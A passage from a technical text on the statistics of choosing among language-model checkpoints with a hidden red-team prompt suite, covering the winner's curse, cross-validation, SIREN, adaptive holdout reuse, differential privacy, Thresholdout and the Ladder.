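The first step applies the margin to the winner, the second uses the fact that no checkpoint scored lower than the winner, and the third applies the margin to the best checkpoint. In the running example, the winner is at most 12.3 points worse than the best checkpoint, with 95% confidence. For the gap to be that large, the winner's score on the suite would have to be too low and the best checkpoint's too high, each by the full margin.

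This guarantee is only relative. If all 50 checkpoints fail on at least half of the prompts, so does the winner.

### Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts

Two checkpoints from one training run often fail on many of the same prompts. Those prompts raise or lower both scores together, so they add little noise to the difference between them. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the difference prompt by prompt. For a pair of checkpoints $a$ and $b$, the variance of the difference on one prompt is

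$$\operatorname{Var}(h_a - h_b) = \operatorname{Var}(h_a) + \operatorname{Var}(h_b) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(h_a, h_b).$$

Suppose $a$ fails on 80 of the 1,000 prompts and $b$ fails on 60, and both fail on 50 of the same prompts. The difference is 2 points. If the two scores came from separate samples, the usual approximate 95% interval would run from −0.2 to 4.2 points, so it would be unclear which checkpoint was safer. The paired interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points.

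There is also an exact test that uses only the 40 prompts on which the checkpoints disagree. If both had the same failure rate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either checkpoint, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time.

Pairing narrows the interval only if the checkpoints share more failures than expected by chance. Here, chance would produce about five shared failures, and with exactly that overlap the paired and unpaired intervals would have the same width. With less overlap, the paired interval is wider, but it is still the correct one because the checkpoints faced the same prompts. Overlap can fall below chance when training that makes a model refuse requests in one disguise also makes it accept them in another.

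Pairing barely tightens the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, because the inequality uses only the range of the differences, which is twice as wide as the range of a single verdict. Applying it to the differences between the best checkpoint and the other 49 reduces the 12.3 points above to 11.7. Pairing helps mainly with methods that use the variance or count the disagreements.

Paired tests also need a correction for the number of comparisons. If the developer compares 49 new checkpoints with the current model, the union bound raises the 0.2% for a 30 to 10 split to about 11%, so that split is no longer convincing. A 31 to 9 split would still pass at the 5% level.

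### The winner's curse

The lowest observed score tends to overstate the selected checkpoint's true safety, a bias known as the winner's curse, because choosing the lowest score favours checkpoints that were lucky as well as those that are safe.

Take 50 checkpoints that each have a true failure rate of exactly 1%, and a suite of 300 prompts. A given checkpoint passes all 300 with probability

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

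If the checkpoints' failures are independent of one another, the probability that at least one of the 50 has a perfect score is

$$1 - (1 - 0.049)^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

For a single checkpoint fixed in advance, zero failures on 300 prompts would give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 0.994%. That claim is false for every checkpoint in this example, but the developer would get a result that seems to support it 92% of the time. Allowing for all 50 candidates raises the upper limit to 2.3%, which is true of all of them. The choice does no harm here because all 50 checkpoints are equally safe, so the only mistake is in the reported score.

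*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind CART) simulated the effect with 500 test items and candidates of equal quality. With one candidate, the reported score was correct on average. With 50, the winner's score was 4.29 percentage points too high on average, and the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 49.3% of the time. The intervals missed because they were centred on an inflated score. If anything, they were too wide for the scatter in the winners' scores.

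The problem is smaller when the checkpoints are similar. If all 50 fail on the same prompts, they pass or fail the suite together, and the probability of a perfect score stays at 4.9%. If only half of each checkpoint's failures are on prompts that all 50 fail, a perfect score is possible only when the suite contains none of those shared prompts, which has a probability of about 22%.

The same is true of average scores. If 50 checkpoints each had a true rate of 8% and were tested on 1,000 prompts, the lowest score would average about 6.1% if the scores were independent and about 7.4% if every pair had a correlation of 0.9. Similarity may also partly explain why choosing among eight checkpoints changed the results so little in the self-report study described earlier. The union bound remains valid for similar checkpoints, but it is wider than necessary because it adds the probabilities of their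 errors as if those errors never coincided.

The most direct remedy is to choose on some prompts and report the score on others. If the developer chooses with 500 of the 1,000 prompts, the winner is a single fixed checkpoint as far as the remaining 500 are concerned. Its margin there is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \cdot 500}} \approx 0.061,$$

almost the same as the 6.2 points from the finite-list bound with all 1,000 prompts. For an even split at 95% confidence, the two margins are equal at 40 candidates. With a longer list, splitting gives the narrower margin for the reported score. But it makes the choice itself less reliable, since the guarantee relative to the best candidate grows from 12.3 to 17.4 points when only 500 prompts decide the winner.

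### What cross-validation estimates

Cross-validation avoids giving up half the data by using every item for both training and testing, in different rounds. A researcher usually divides the data into five parts, called folds, trains a model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The estimate is the average of the five error rates.

In *Beating the Holdout*, Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999) gave the first theoretical justification for preferring k-fold cross-validation to a single holdout. They proved that the cross-validation estimate is, on average, more accurate than one from a held-out set the size of a single fold. With ten folds of 100 prompts, the comparison is with a holdout of 100, which has a Hoeffding margin of 13.6 points. The cross-validation estimate can be much more accurate than that, but the theorem does not guarantee the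 precision of 1,000 independent test prompts.

How much better it is depends on the learning algorithm's stability. Kearns and Ron (1999), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, studied the extreme case in which each fold is a single example. Their "sanity-check" bounds guarantee that the estimate is not much worse than using the training error. The bounds require error stability, meaning roughly that removing one training example rarely changes the trained model's true error by much. Kearns and Ron also proved that some such condition is necessary. For algorithms that minimise training error, the worst-case bounds still depend on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of possible models is. Large neural networks are so flexible that such worst-case bounds have little practical value for them.

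A developer usually wants the failure rate of one particular checkpoint, but cross-validation mostly estimates the average error of models trained on other data sets of the same size. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that cross-validation estimates this average better than it estimates the error of the model trained on the data at hand.

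They illustrate the result with two data sets that have the same inputs but different random outcomes. Cross-validation on the first data set estimates the error of the model trained on that data set no better than cross-validation on the second does. The proof covers only linear regression, and in their simulations of logistic regression the estimate was weakly correlated with the individual model's error. It is an open question whether large language models behave the same way, but there is no general reason to assume that a cross-validated score describes the checkpoint the developer finally trains.

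The usual confidence intervals for cross-validation can also be too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 observations and 1,000 input variables, and intervals meant to miss 10% of the time missed 31% of the time. Each observation was used for both training and testing, so the errors in different folds were correlated, which the standard formula ignores. The intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss only 10% of the time.

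Bates and colleagues cite earlier work showing that comparing two models by cross-validation is, in some sense, statistically easier than estimating the error of either.

### Splitting the prompts or retraining the model

Cross-validation of finished checkpoints can mean two different procedures. The one that needs less computation, used in the self-report study, keeps the models fixed and splits only the test prompts. With five folds, the developer picks the checkpoint with the lowest failure rate on four folds and records its failure rate on the fifth. The developer can calculate these rates from the existing test results.

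The average of the five rates estimates how well the selection rule performs when applied to 800 prompts. Different rounds can pick different checkpoints, so the average may not describe any one of them. The developer can still use it to check whether the lowest score holds up on other prompts, provided that no checkpoint was trained on the suite.

Adversarial training often violates that condition, because the developer adds successful attacks to the training data together with the desired responses, usually refusals. If a checkpoint was trained on all 1,000 prompts, every fold contains prompts it has already learned to refuse, so splitting the suite afterwards does not help. The developer then has to train again for each fold, leaving out that fold's prompts.

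For example, a developer with five training recipes and five folds would train 25 models, each on 800 of the prompts, and test each one on the other 200. If only the last stage of training uses the prompts, all 25 runs can start from the same earlier checkpoint. But if an earlier stage also uses them, the developer has to repeat that stage too.

The result estimates each recipe's average performance over training sets, not the performance of a single model. After choosing a recipe, the developer would normally retrain with it on all 1,000 prompts, producing a checkpoint that no fold has tested. A guarantee for the released checkpoint requires prompts that were not used in its training.

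Blum and colleagues also proposed progressive validation, in which the developer tests the model on an example, adds that example to the training data, and runs the learning algorithm again. They found its estimate in many ways as good as that of a single holdout, although it withholds only half as many examples from training on average. A red team could do the same with batches of new prompts, recording the failure rate on each batch before the developer trains on it. The average failure rate would then describe the sequence of models, including early ones trained on few attacks.

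### Nested cross-validation

Using cross-validation to choose among recipes reintroduces the winner's curse, because the lowest of several cross-validated failure rates is partly due to luck. Nested cross-validation addresses this by repeating the entire selection within each fold of an outer cross-validation.

1. Divide the prompts into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the other four folds again, and use ordinary cross-validation within them to score every recipe.
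3. Choose the recipe with the lowest score and train it on all four folds.
4. Test the resulting checkpoint on the outer fold. Nothing in steps 2 and 3 may use that fold, including decisions about when to stop training.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other outer folds and average the five failure rates.
6. Run the selection once more on all the prompts to obtain the checkpoint for release.

The average from step 5 estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the choice. The best inner score from step 2 cannot replace it. For finished checkpoints that never trained on the suite, steps 2 and 3 reduce to choosing the checkpoint with the lowest score on four folds, as in the simpler procedure above.

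With retraining, the number of training runs grows quickly. Five recipes, five outer folds and four inner folds require 100 inner training runs, plus one more for each outer fold. That may be practical for a short fine-tuning stage, but hardly for the full training of a large model.

Bates and colleagues use the name "nested cross-validation" for a related method that estimates the uncertainty for one training procedure and does not select a model. It compares inner estimates with the results on outer folds over many random splits to set the width of the confidence interval. In one of their simulations with 90 observations, the ordinary intervals missed 28% of the time and the nested ones 13%, against a target of 10%. The nested intervals were about one and a half times as wide.

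### Folds that leave out whole attack families

Random folds test a model on new prompts of familiar kinds. If a suite contains role play, translated requests and coded messages, a random split puts all three in every fold. A model that has learned to refuse role-play attacks will score well on the held-out ones, even if it would fail on any new kind of attack.

Grouped folds keep related prompts together. At a minimum, all prompts from one template belong in the same fold, for the same reason that templates are the units of the sample. To test how the model handles new kinds of attack, the developer puts each attack family in a single fold, trains and selects without that fold, and then tests on it. If the failure rate is 2% with random folds and 40% with folds grouped by family, training has mostly taught the model to recognise the families in the suite.

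For checkpoints that never trained on the suite, grouped folds test only whether the checkpoint that does best on some families also does well on the others. In both cases, the result for each family is worth reporting because an average can hide one family that almost always succeeds.

Grouped folds are better suited to finding a weakness than to certifying that none exists, partly because they cover few attack families. Even with eight families drawn independently from a population of such families, the Hoeffding margin for the average would be 48 points. That margin also assumes random draws from a fixed population, which is doubtful because attackers do not invent methods that way.

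### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues developed SIREN, a method for reporting the results of a selection. They study language model configurations, such as instructions and worked examples, that an automated tuner finds by trial and error on benchmark questions. The statistical problem is the same if the candidates are checkpoints.

SIREN starts after the search has ended. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a separate pool of test items.

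1. Divide the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
2. Calculate each candidate's average score $s_k$ on the scoring half, and convert the scores into weights with the softmax formula

$$q_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{s_\ell/\tau}}.$$

3. Multiply each candidate's score on the held-out half by its weight and add up the results.
4. Repeat this for ten random splits and average.
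5. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which multiplies each item's contribution to the result by a random number, 2,000 times over, and records how much the total varies.

An item affects the estimate directly when it is in a held-out half and indirectly when it is in a scoring half, where it changes the weights. In one set of simulations, 95% intervals that ignored the indirect effect covered the true value as little as 91.7% of the time, while coverage with the full bootstrap stayed between 94.3% and 95.3%.

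The softmax makes the choice gradual. If the developer always takes the highest score, changing one item can switch the winner when two candidates are nearly tied, and the mathematical justification for the bootstrap no longer holds. Near such ties, coverage fell to 89.8% when taking the highest score but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with softmax.

But because the choice is gradual, SIREN estimates the result for a developer who picks a candidate at random, with the weights as probabilities, whereas most developers release the checkpoint with the best score. The parameter $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best candidate, and the main experiments use $\tau = 1$. If one checkpoint passes 92% of prompts and nine others pass 80%, the best one gets a weight of only 11% at $\tau = 1$, so the result is close to a plain average over the shortlist. Its weight rises to 27% at $\tau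 = 0.1$ and to almost 100% at $\tau = 0.01$.

This matters for interpreting the results on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven open models on mathematics and law with two tuners and four search budgets, 176 combinations in all. The shortlists had six or ten candidates, and the test pools had more than 1,000 questions. They compared SIREN with three alternatives: reporting the winner's own score, choosing on one half of the pool and scoring on the other, and averaging ten such splits.

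| Reporting method | Average error against SIREN's target | Average error against the method's own target |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's own score | 1.85 points | 0.22 points |
| One split, best candidate | 1.67 points | 1.28 points |
| Ten splits, best candidate | 1.30 points | 0.56 points |
| SIREN | 0.24 points | 0.24 points |

In the first column, SIREN looks far better than the alternatives. It also correctly identified whether tuning had improved on the default configuration in 167 of the 176 cases, compared with 109 for the winner's own score. However, much of that gap arises because the best candidate is better than a weighted average of the shortlist. In the second column, where each method estimates the performance of its own selection rule, the winner's score is as accurate as SIREN, and both correctly identified whether tuning had helped in 165 cases.

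The second column is the relevant one for a developer who will release the best-scoring checkpoint. It suggests that the winner's curse is small with ten candidates and a thousand items, and that the precision lost by using a single split can outweigh the bias it removes. The simulation with 50 equal candidates and 500 items shows how quickly this can change with more candidates and fewer items. The second column is also based on redrawing the existing test items, not on testing with newly written questions.

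SIREN's guarantee requires i.i.d. items and a shortlist that is independent of the evaluation pool, so the developer must freeze the shortlist before using any of the pool's results. The guarantee is approximate and becomes exact only as the pool grows while the number of candidates stays fixed. The finite-list bound is wider, but it holds for any number of prompts.

The guarantee is also conditional on the search that produced the shortlist, so it doesn't cover how the results might differ if the developer ran the search again. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran the tuning ten times, twice on each of five development samples, and singled out one run in advance. Under SIREN's rule, that run's shortlist scored 0.47 points below the average for the configurations that all ten runs returned. The 95% interval for the difference, −2.98 to 1.89 points, was too wide to show that the two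 were equivalent. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended adaptive search to future work. Neither SIREN's guarantee nor the finite-list bound covers a checkpoint that the developer trains in response to the pool's results.

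## Reusing the suite when its results shape the next checkpoint

Developers usually test one of the 50 checkpoints, look at its failure rate, change something in the training, and test the next checkpoint on the same 1,000 hidden prompts. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, gives the example of a company that tests every improvement to a system on one internal benchmark before deploying it, and warns that the benchmark can eventually become unreliable.

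### Where the finite-list proof fails

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe this way of working with a rule $g$ that turns all earlier checkpoints and scores into the next checkpoint:

$$c_t = g\big(c_1, \hat{R}(c_1), \dots, c_{t-1}, \hat{R}(c_{t-1})\big).$$

The union bound in the finite-list proof still holds, but Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to each checkpoint. Checkpoint 12, for example, depends on the prompts through the scores of the first eleven.

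The list also now includes a checkpoint that is never trained. Suppose the developer would train one successor if the first checkpoint scored below 8% and a different one otherwise. Only two checkpoints will be trained, but which two depends partly on the prompts, so a valid bound has to cover all three possible checkpoints.

### Counting transcripts

The transcript is the full record of what the developer has learned from the hidden prompts. When the developer trains checkpoint 50, the transcript consists of 49 failure rates. Each rate is a number of failures out of 1,000, so it has 1,001 possible values, and there are $1001^{49}$, or about $10^{147}$, possible transcripts.

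For each transcript, the developer's rule leads to one particular version of checkpoint 50. Nobody has to train these versions or write them down. It is enough that the rule fixes them before anyone draws the prompts, because Hoeffding's inequality then holds for each one. (If training involves random numbers, the argument applies to every fixed choice of those numbers.) The checkpoint that the developer really trains is one of these versions, so the finite-list bound covers it with $K = 1001^{49}$:

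$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05) + 49 \ln 1001}{2000}} \approx 0.41.$$

The margin grows from 6.2 points to about 41, so a checkpoint that fails on 8% of the suite could have a true failure rate as high as 49%. It grows this much because each exact score adds 6.9 to the numerator, while the choice among 50 fixed checkpoints added only 3.9 in total. Including all the possible versions of the other 49 checkpoints does not change the margin at this precision.

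The calculation assumes that the developer sees only scores. A list of which prompts a checkpoint failed on has $2^{1000}$ possible values, and seeing one such list raises the margin for the next checkpoint to 59 points.

Dwork and colleagues prove in general that if the suite is misleading with probability at most $\beta$ for every fixed transcript, and there are $N$ possible transcripts, then it is misleading for the transcript that occurs with probability at most $N\beta$. This step makes no assumption about how the prompts arose. The i.i.d. condition is needed only to obtain $\beta$, when Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error for one fixed transcript. For a suite of 50 templates with 20 variants each, $n$ in Hoeffding's inequality is 50, and the margin exceeds 100 points. If the attack procedure is stateless, seeds can take the place of prompts. But if red-teamers wrote the prompts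 against earlier checkpoints, the bound for a fixed transcript is already wrong, and multiplying it by $N$ does not correct it.

### A majority vote of random guesses

The 41 points are an upper limit on the damage, and Blum and Hardt show that a very simple strategy can cause some of it. Suppose a classifier labels prompts as harmful or harmless, and the hidden set contains 1,000 prompts, 500 of each kind. A slight variant of their strategy works as follows.

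1. Submit $k$ classifiers that label every prompt at random, so that each has a true accuracy of 50%.
2. Look at the reported accuracies. Keep every classifier that scored above 50%, and reverse all the labels of those that scored below.
3. Build a final classifier that labels each prompt by a majority vote of the $k$ classifiers.

A random classifier's score misses 50% by about 1.3 points on average, so after step 2 each one agrees with 51.3% of the hidden labels. The vote adds up these small advantages. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the final classifier's accuracy on the hidden set is approximately

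$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

which is about 57% after 50 submissions and 71% after 500. These figures come from a normal approximation, not from Blum and Hardt's paper. On new prompts the votes are still coin tosses, and the true accuracy remains 50%.

The finite-list margin for 51 classifiers is 6.2 points, but the final classifier's score is typically 7 points too high. The bound therefore fails in an ordinary run of this strategy.

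In the original version, the attacker discards the worse half of the submissions instead of reversing them. The same approximation gives about 55% after 50 submissions and a little over 65% after 500. Blum and Hardt prove that the apparent gain is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, with probability 2/3. The proof holds even if reported scores are wrong by up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 3.2 points for 1,000 items, so rounding to a whole percentage does not prevent the attack. They also simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The reported error fell well below one half, while the error on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half.

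Developers normally keep whatever changes improved the score and combine them, which was enough to cause the 5-point error in the earlier example with 80 disguises. They do not submit random guesses, though, and a language model is harder to adjust than a list of labels.

### Short descriptions

Giving the developer a transcript with fewer possible values reduces the margin obtained by transcript counting. If each test reveals only whether the checkpoint passed a fixed limit, the 49 results have $2^{49}$ possible values instead of $1001^{49}$. The margin for all 50 checkpoints is then about 14 points.

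Dwork and colleagues go further with SparseValidate, a method that lets the developer ask any yes-or-no question about the hidden set, such as whether a checkpoint's failure rate there is much higher than on open practice prompts. A "yes" is an alarm that something is wrong, and the method stops answering after a fixed number of alarms. A long series of answers with few alarms can be described briefly by recording only where the alarms occurred. With 49 questions and at most three alarms, about 20,000 transcripts are possible, and the margin for all 50 checkpoints is 9.0 points.

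The answers can concern any property of the data set, not only averages. The number of answers still matters, and so does the developer's restraint, because a developer who keeps asking about bad checkpoints uses up the alarms and then gets no more answers. Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, applies the same kind of counting to a record of best scores.

### Stability and differential privacy

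A developer can also safely receive detailed results if replacing any one prompt in the suite would barely change them. Training then cannot exploit the quirks of the particular sample of prompts.

Differential privacy makes this precise. Researchers developed it to publish statistics about people without revealing whether any one person's record was in the data. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure that reports on a suite. It is $(\lambda,\gamma)$-differentially private if, for all suites $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one prompt and every set $O$ of possible reports,

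$$P(M(S) \in O) \le e^{\lambda}\, P(M(S') \in O) + \gamma.$$

(Here $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ replace the usual $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, which already stand for the margin and the error probability.) The smaller $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are, the less the report can depend on any one prompt.

The standard way to achieve this is to add random noise. Replacing one of 1,000 prompts changes a failure rate by at most 0.1 points. Suppose the procedure adds noise with an average size of 2 points from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with exponential tails. Then $\lambda = 0.1/2 = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0$, so replacing a prompt changes the probability of any report by a factor of at most about 1.05.

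Anything a developer computes from a differentially private report, without further access to the suite, is differentially private to the same degree. This includes the next checkpoint, however complicated the training, so the theory requires no assumptions about the developer's reasoning.

The losses from repeated reports add up, even when each question depends on earlier answers. After 49 reports with $\lambda = 0.05$, the total is at most 2.45. If one accepts $\gamma = 0.001$, a finer theorem lowers this bound to about 1.4, because the losses partly cancel and their total grows roughly with the square root of the number of reports. Not every protection against overfitting has this property, which is called composition. In *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization*, Nissim, Smith and colleagues (2018) construct about $\log n$ procedures that each protect almost perfectly against overfitting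 but give no useful protection together.

The link to failure rates is a theorem that Dwork and colleagues state for several cases. In the simplest, $\gamma = 0$ and the whole process that leads to a checkpoint is differentially private with $\lambda = \varepsilon$. Then

$$P\big(|\hat{R}(c) - R(c)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 6e^{-n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\hat{R}(c)$ is the checkpoint's exact score on the suite, before any noise. The inequality resembles Hoeffding's, with worse constants, but it holds for a checkpoint that the developer trained in response to the reports. As in transcript counting, the proof applies a concentration inequality for independent items to each fixed output, and this step requires i.i.d. prompts.

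Dwork and colleagues connect the two repairs through a quantity called max-information, which measures how much more probable any particular data set can become once someone knows the output. If that factor is at most $2^b$, then the probability of a misleading score is at most $2^b$ times what it would be for an output unrelated to the data. Differential privacy limits the factor, and short descriptions limit it except with a small probability, so a developer can use both in one project and add up their values of $b$.

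### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, also from Dwork and colleagues, uses differential privacy to save the hidden set for when it is needed. It requires an open set, which the developer can use freely, and a hidden set from the same distribution. Before testing, the developer chooses a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$ for the number of corrections allowed from the hidden set. For each checkpoint, the algorithm works as follows.

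1. If the budget is used up, give no answer.
2. Calculate the checkpoint's failure rate on the open set and on the hidden set.
3. Add random noise to the threshold $T$, and compare it with the difference between the two rates.
4. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, report the failure rate on the open set. The developer learns only that the open score is roughly right.
5. If the difference is above it, report the hidden failure rate with fresh noise added, and reduce the budget by one.

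The noise in step 3 stops the developer from working out the hidden rate by testing many checkpoints close to the threshold. Most of the savings come from step 4. The developer can test a number of checkpoints exponential in $n$, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than $n^2$.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data, with 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items. Each item had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. A simulated analyst selected attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign. The analyst then combined up to 500 of them into a classifier by a simple vote.

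With an ordinary holdout, the classifier with 500 attributes had a reported accuracy of over 63% on both the training and holdout sets, averaged over 100 runs. This agreement would have reassured most analysts, although the holdout had helped to choose the attributes. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, with a threshold of 4 points, the classifier's actual accuracy on the holdout showed essentially no overfitting. The reported accuracy was off by up to 4 points, because the algorithm returns the training score whenever the two scores are that close. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout despite the noise.

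These experiments used normally distributed noise, with less of it and a smaller threshold than the proof requires, so they support the idea more than the stated guarantee. They were also easier than checkpoint selection. A developer who trains a model to refuse the open prompts will often get a failure rate near zero on them. If the failure rate on the hidden prompts is 8%, the difference between the two rates exceeds the threshold for nearly every checkpoint, and the budget runs out quickly. The open set therefore has to contain prompts that the developer looks at but does not train on.

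### How the required sample grows

For a fixed list of $k$ tests and a margin $\varepsilon$, the required number of prompts grows like $\ln k / \varepsilon^2$. If the tests are adaptive and the scores are exact, Nissim and colleagues show that a number of order $k/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adding carefully chosen noise to the scores reduces this to order $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$.

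The square root comes from the composition theorem. One prompt changes a score by an amount proportional to $1/n$, so at a fixed noise level each report has a privacy loss proportional to $1/n$. After $k$ reports the total loss is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{k}/n$, which stays constant if $n$ grows like $\sqrt{k}$. A suite of $n$ prompts can therefore support on the order of $n^2$ adaptive tests with noise at a fixed accuracy. When the number of checkpoints rises from 50 to 5,000, a fixed list needs about 1.6 times as many prompts, adaptive tests with noise need about 10 times as many, and adaptive tests with exact scores need about 100 times as many.

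Two results show that this limit is close to the best possible for a general-purpose method. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient procedure can accurately answer slightly more than $n^3$ adaptive questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the number to order $n^2$, which matches what noise achieves. Both results rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also require that the items have too many possible values for the sample to cover most of them, which is true of prompts. Procedures with unlimited computing time can do better in some cases, but not when the items have on the order of $n^2$ yes-or-no attributes.

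The worst-case analyst in these proofs knows the distribution exactly but not which items are in the sample. The analyst asks questions built from a fingerprinting code, a scheme invented to trace pirated films to the customer who leaked them. Accurate answers gradually reveal which items the sample contains. In Hardt and Ullman's version, about $n^2$ questions identify one item, and the analyst repeats this until they know almost the whole sample. They can then easily ask a question for which the sample gives a badly wrong answer.

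An ordinary developer is less well informed and less hostile than the adversary in these theorems. A developer who wrote the prompt generator does know the distribution, but would still have to run on the order of a million queries against a suite of 1,000 prompts, ignoring constant factors. The theorems show that no efficient way of reporting scores stays accurate for every possible developer and any number of tests. They don't predict that 50 rounds of normal training will spoil a suite.

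Nissim and colleagues add a bound that includes the margin $\varepsilon$. They show that any method that guarantees post hoc generalisation needs at least $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$ items, up to logarithmic factors. A method has this property if nobody who sees only its reports can find a question on which the sample and the population differ much. The proofs for all general-purpose methods known at the time relied on this property, so a large improvement would need a different kind of argument.

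### Rounds of adaptivity

A developer who tests 50 checkpoints may make fewer than 50 adaptive decisions. For example, they might train 25 checkpoints, test them all, and use the results to plan the other 25. This process has two rounds, because nothing within a batch depends on that batch's results.

*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports that when an analyst reuses the same data and receives exact answers, going from one round to two raises the worst-case error from order $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ to order $\sqrt{k/n}$. The majority vote of random guesses needs only two rounds, because the attacker submits all the random classifiers together and responds to their scores once.

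If there are only a few rounds, though, the developer can divide the suite among them. With two rounds, each batch of 25 checkpoints gets its own 500 prompts. The second batch depends on the first 500 prompts but not on the 500 that test it, so the finite-list bound applies with $n = 500$ and gives a margin of 8.7 points for all 50 checkpoints. With five rounds of ten checkpoints, each round gets 200 prompts and the margin is 14 points. With 50 rounds, each checkpoint gets 20 prompts and the margin is 44 points, slightly worse than reusing the whole suite with exact scores.

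In general, dividing the suite among $r$ rounds gives a margin of order $\sqrt{r \log k / n}$. Blum and Hardt quote the same rate for an earlier algorithm. Liu and colleagues give a weaker rate, with $r$ outside the square root. But the calculation above supports the stronger rate when the developer announces the rounds in advance.

The best method depends on the number of rounds. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, dividing the data produced the smallest error for an analysis with two rounds, while adding normally distributed noise reduced the error for one with 400. They also wrote a program that calculates an upper limit on the number of rounds from an analysis's code. This could help with an automated training pipeline, but it cannot count decisions people make after looking at a chart of results.

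### What 1,000 prompts allow

The growth rates omit constants, and for a suite of 1,000 prompts the constants determine how the guarantees compare. The table gives the guarantees for 50 checkpoints at 95% confidence, calculated from the bounds above.

| How the developer tests 50 checkpoints | Margin with 1,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed before testing | 6.2 points | 380 |
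| Two rounds of 25, separate prompts | 8.7 points | 760 |
| One at a time, same prompts, pass or fail only | 14 points | 1,900 |
| One at a time, same prompts, exact scores | 41 points | 25,000 |
| One at a time, separate prompts | 44 points | 19,000 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of one correction | no guarantee | 1.3 million |

Thresholdout has the best growth rate for a long series of tests with few corrections, but it ranks last here. Its proof requires very little noise to keep the answers accurate, and then requires an enormous sample for so little noise to provide protection.

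Reporting plain noisy scores works no better at this size. To keep the last checkpoint's exact score within 6.9 points of its true failure rate, the theorem for $\gamma = 0$ allows a total privacy loss of 0.069. Splitting that equally among 49 reports requires Laplace noise with an average size of 71 points, which would make the reports worthless for training. The theorem for $\gamma > 0$ has a better growth rate, but its margin is $13\lambda$, which is more than 100 points even at the smallest $\lambda$ it permits with 1,000 prompts.

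Particular proofs require these sample sizes, but preventing overfitting can take fewer items. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented overfitting with 10,000 holdout items, far fewer than the theorem requires, so a developer may reasonably use it as a precaution. A developer who wants a proven margin from 1,000 prompts would do better to limit the number of rounds or see only pass-or-fail results.

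## Limiting what each test reveals

For 50 checkpoints tested one at a time, the margin is 41 points with exact scores and 14 with pass-or-fail results. Both margins cover every checkpoint, including those the developer discards. A developer who only wants to know about the best checkpoint so far needs less feedback, so there are fewer possible transcripts to count.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where an organiser publishes the best score so far. To apply it to a hidden suite, the developer chooses a step size $\eta$ before the first test. The Ladder then works as follows.

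1. Calculate the new checkpoint's failure rate on the hidden prompts.
2. If this is the first checkpoint, or if its failure rate is lower than the reported best by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and report it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

With a step of 5 points, if checkpoints score 12%, 9%, 6% and 4%, the developer sees 10%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The developer does not learn that the second checkpoint scored better than the first, so they can't build on small differences that may be due to chance.

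Counting the possible transcripts bounds the error. A step of 5 points allows 21 different reports, from 0% to 100%, and the reported value can only fall. Over 50 tests, these reports lead to at most $\binom{70}{21}$, or about $4 \times 10^{17}$, possible checkpoints, compared with about $10^{147}$ for exact scores. With 1,000 prompts, the finite-list bound then gives a margin of 14.9 points for every score. The report can differ from the lowest score by another 5 points, so it is within about 20 points of the lowest true failure rate among the checkpoints tested so far.

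A smaller step makes the reports more precise but allows more of them. In general, about $1/\eta$ improvements are possible, and the number of transcripts for $k$ tests is roughly $(k/\eta)^{1/\eta}$. The best balance between the two errors makes both of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

which is the rate that Blum and Hardt prove. The exponent is worse than the $1/2$ for a fixed list, but the number of tests appears only inside a logarithm. For 5,000 tests with a step of 5 points, the total error is about 31 points, whereas transcript counting with exact scores gives no guarantee at all.

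### One bit per test

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studies a version of the Ladder that reports even less, only whether the new checkpoint beats the best one so far. The developer sets a maximum number of tests $T$ and a maximum number of improvements in advance, and stops on reaching either.

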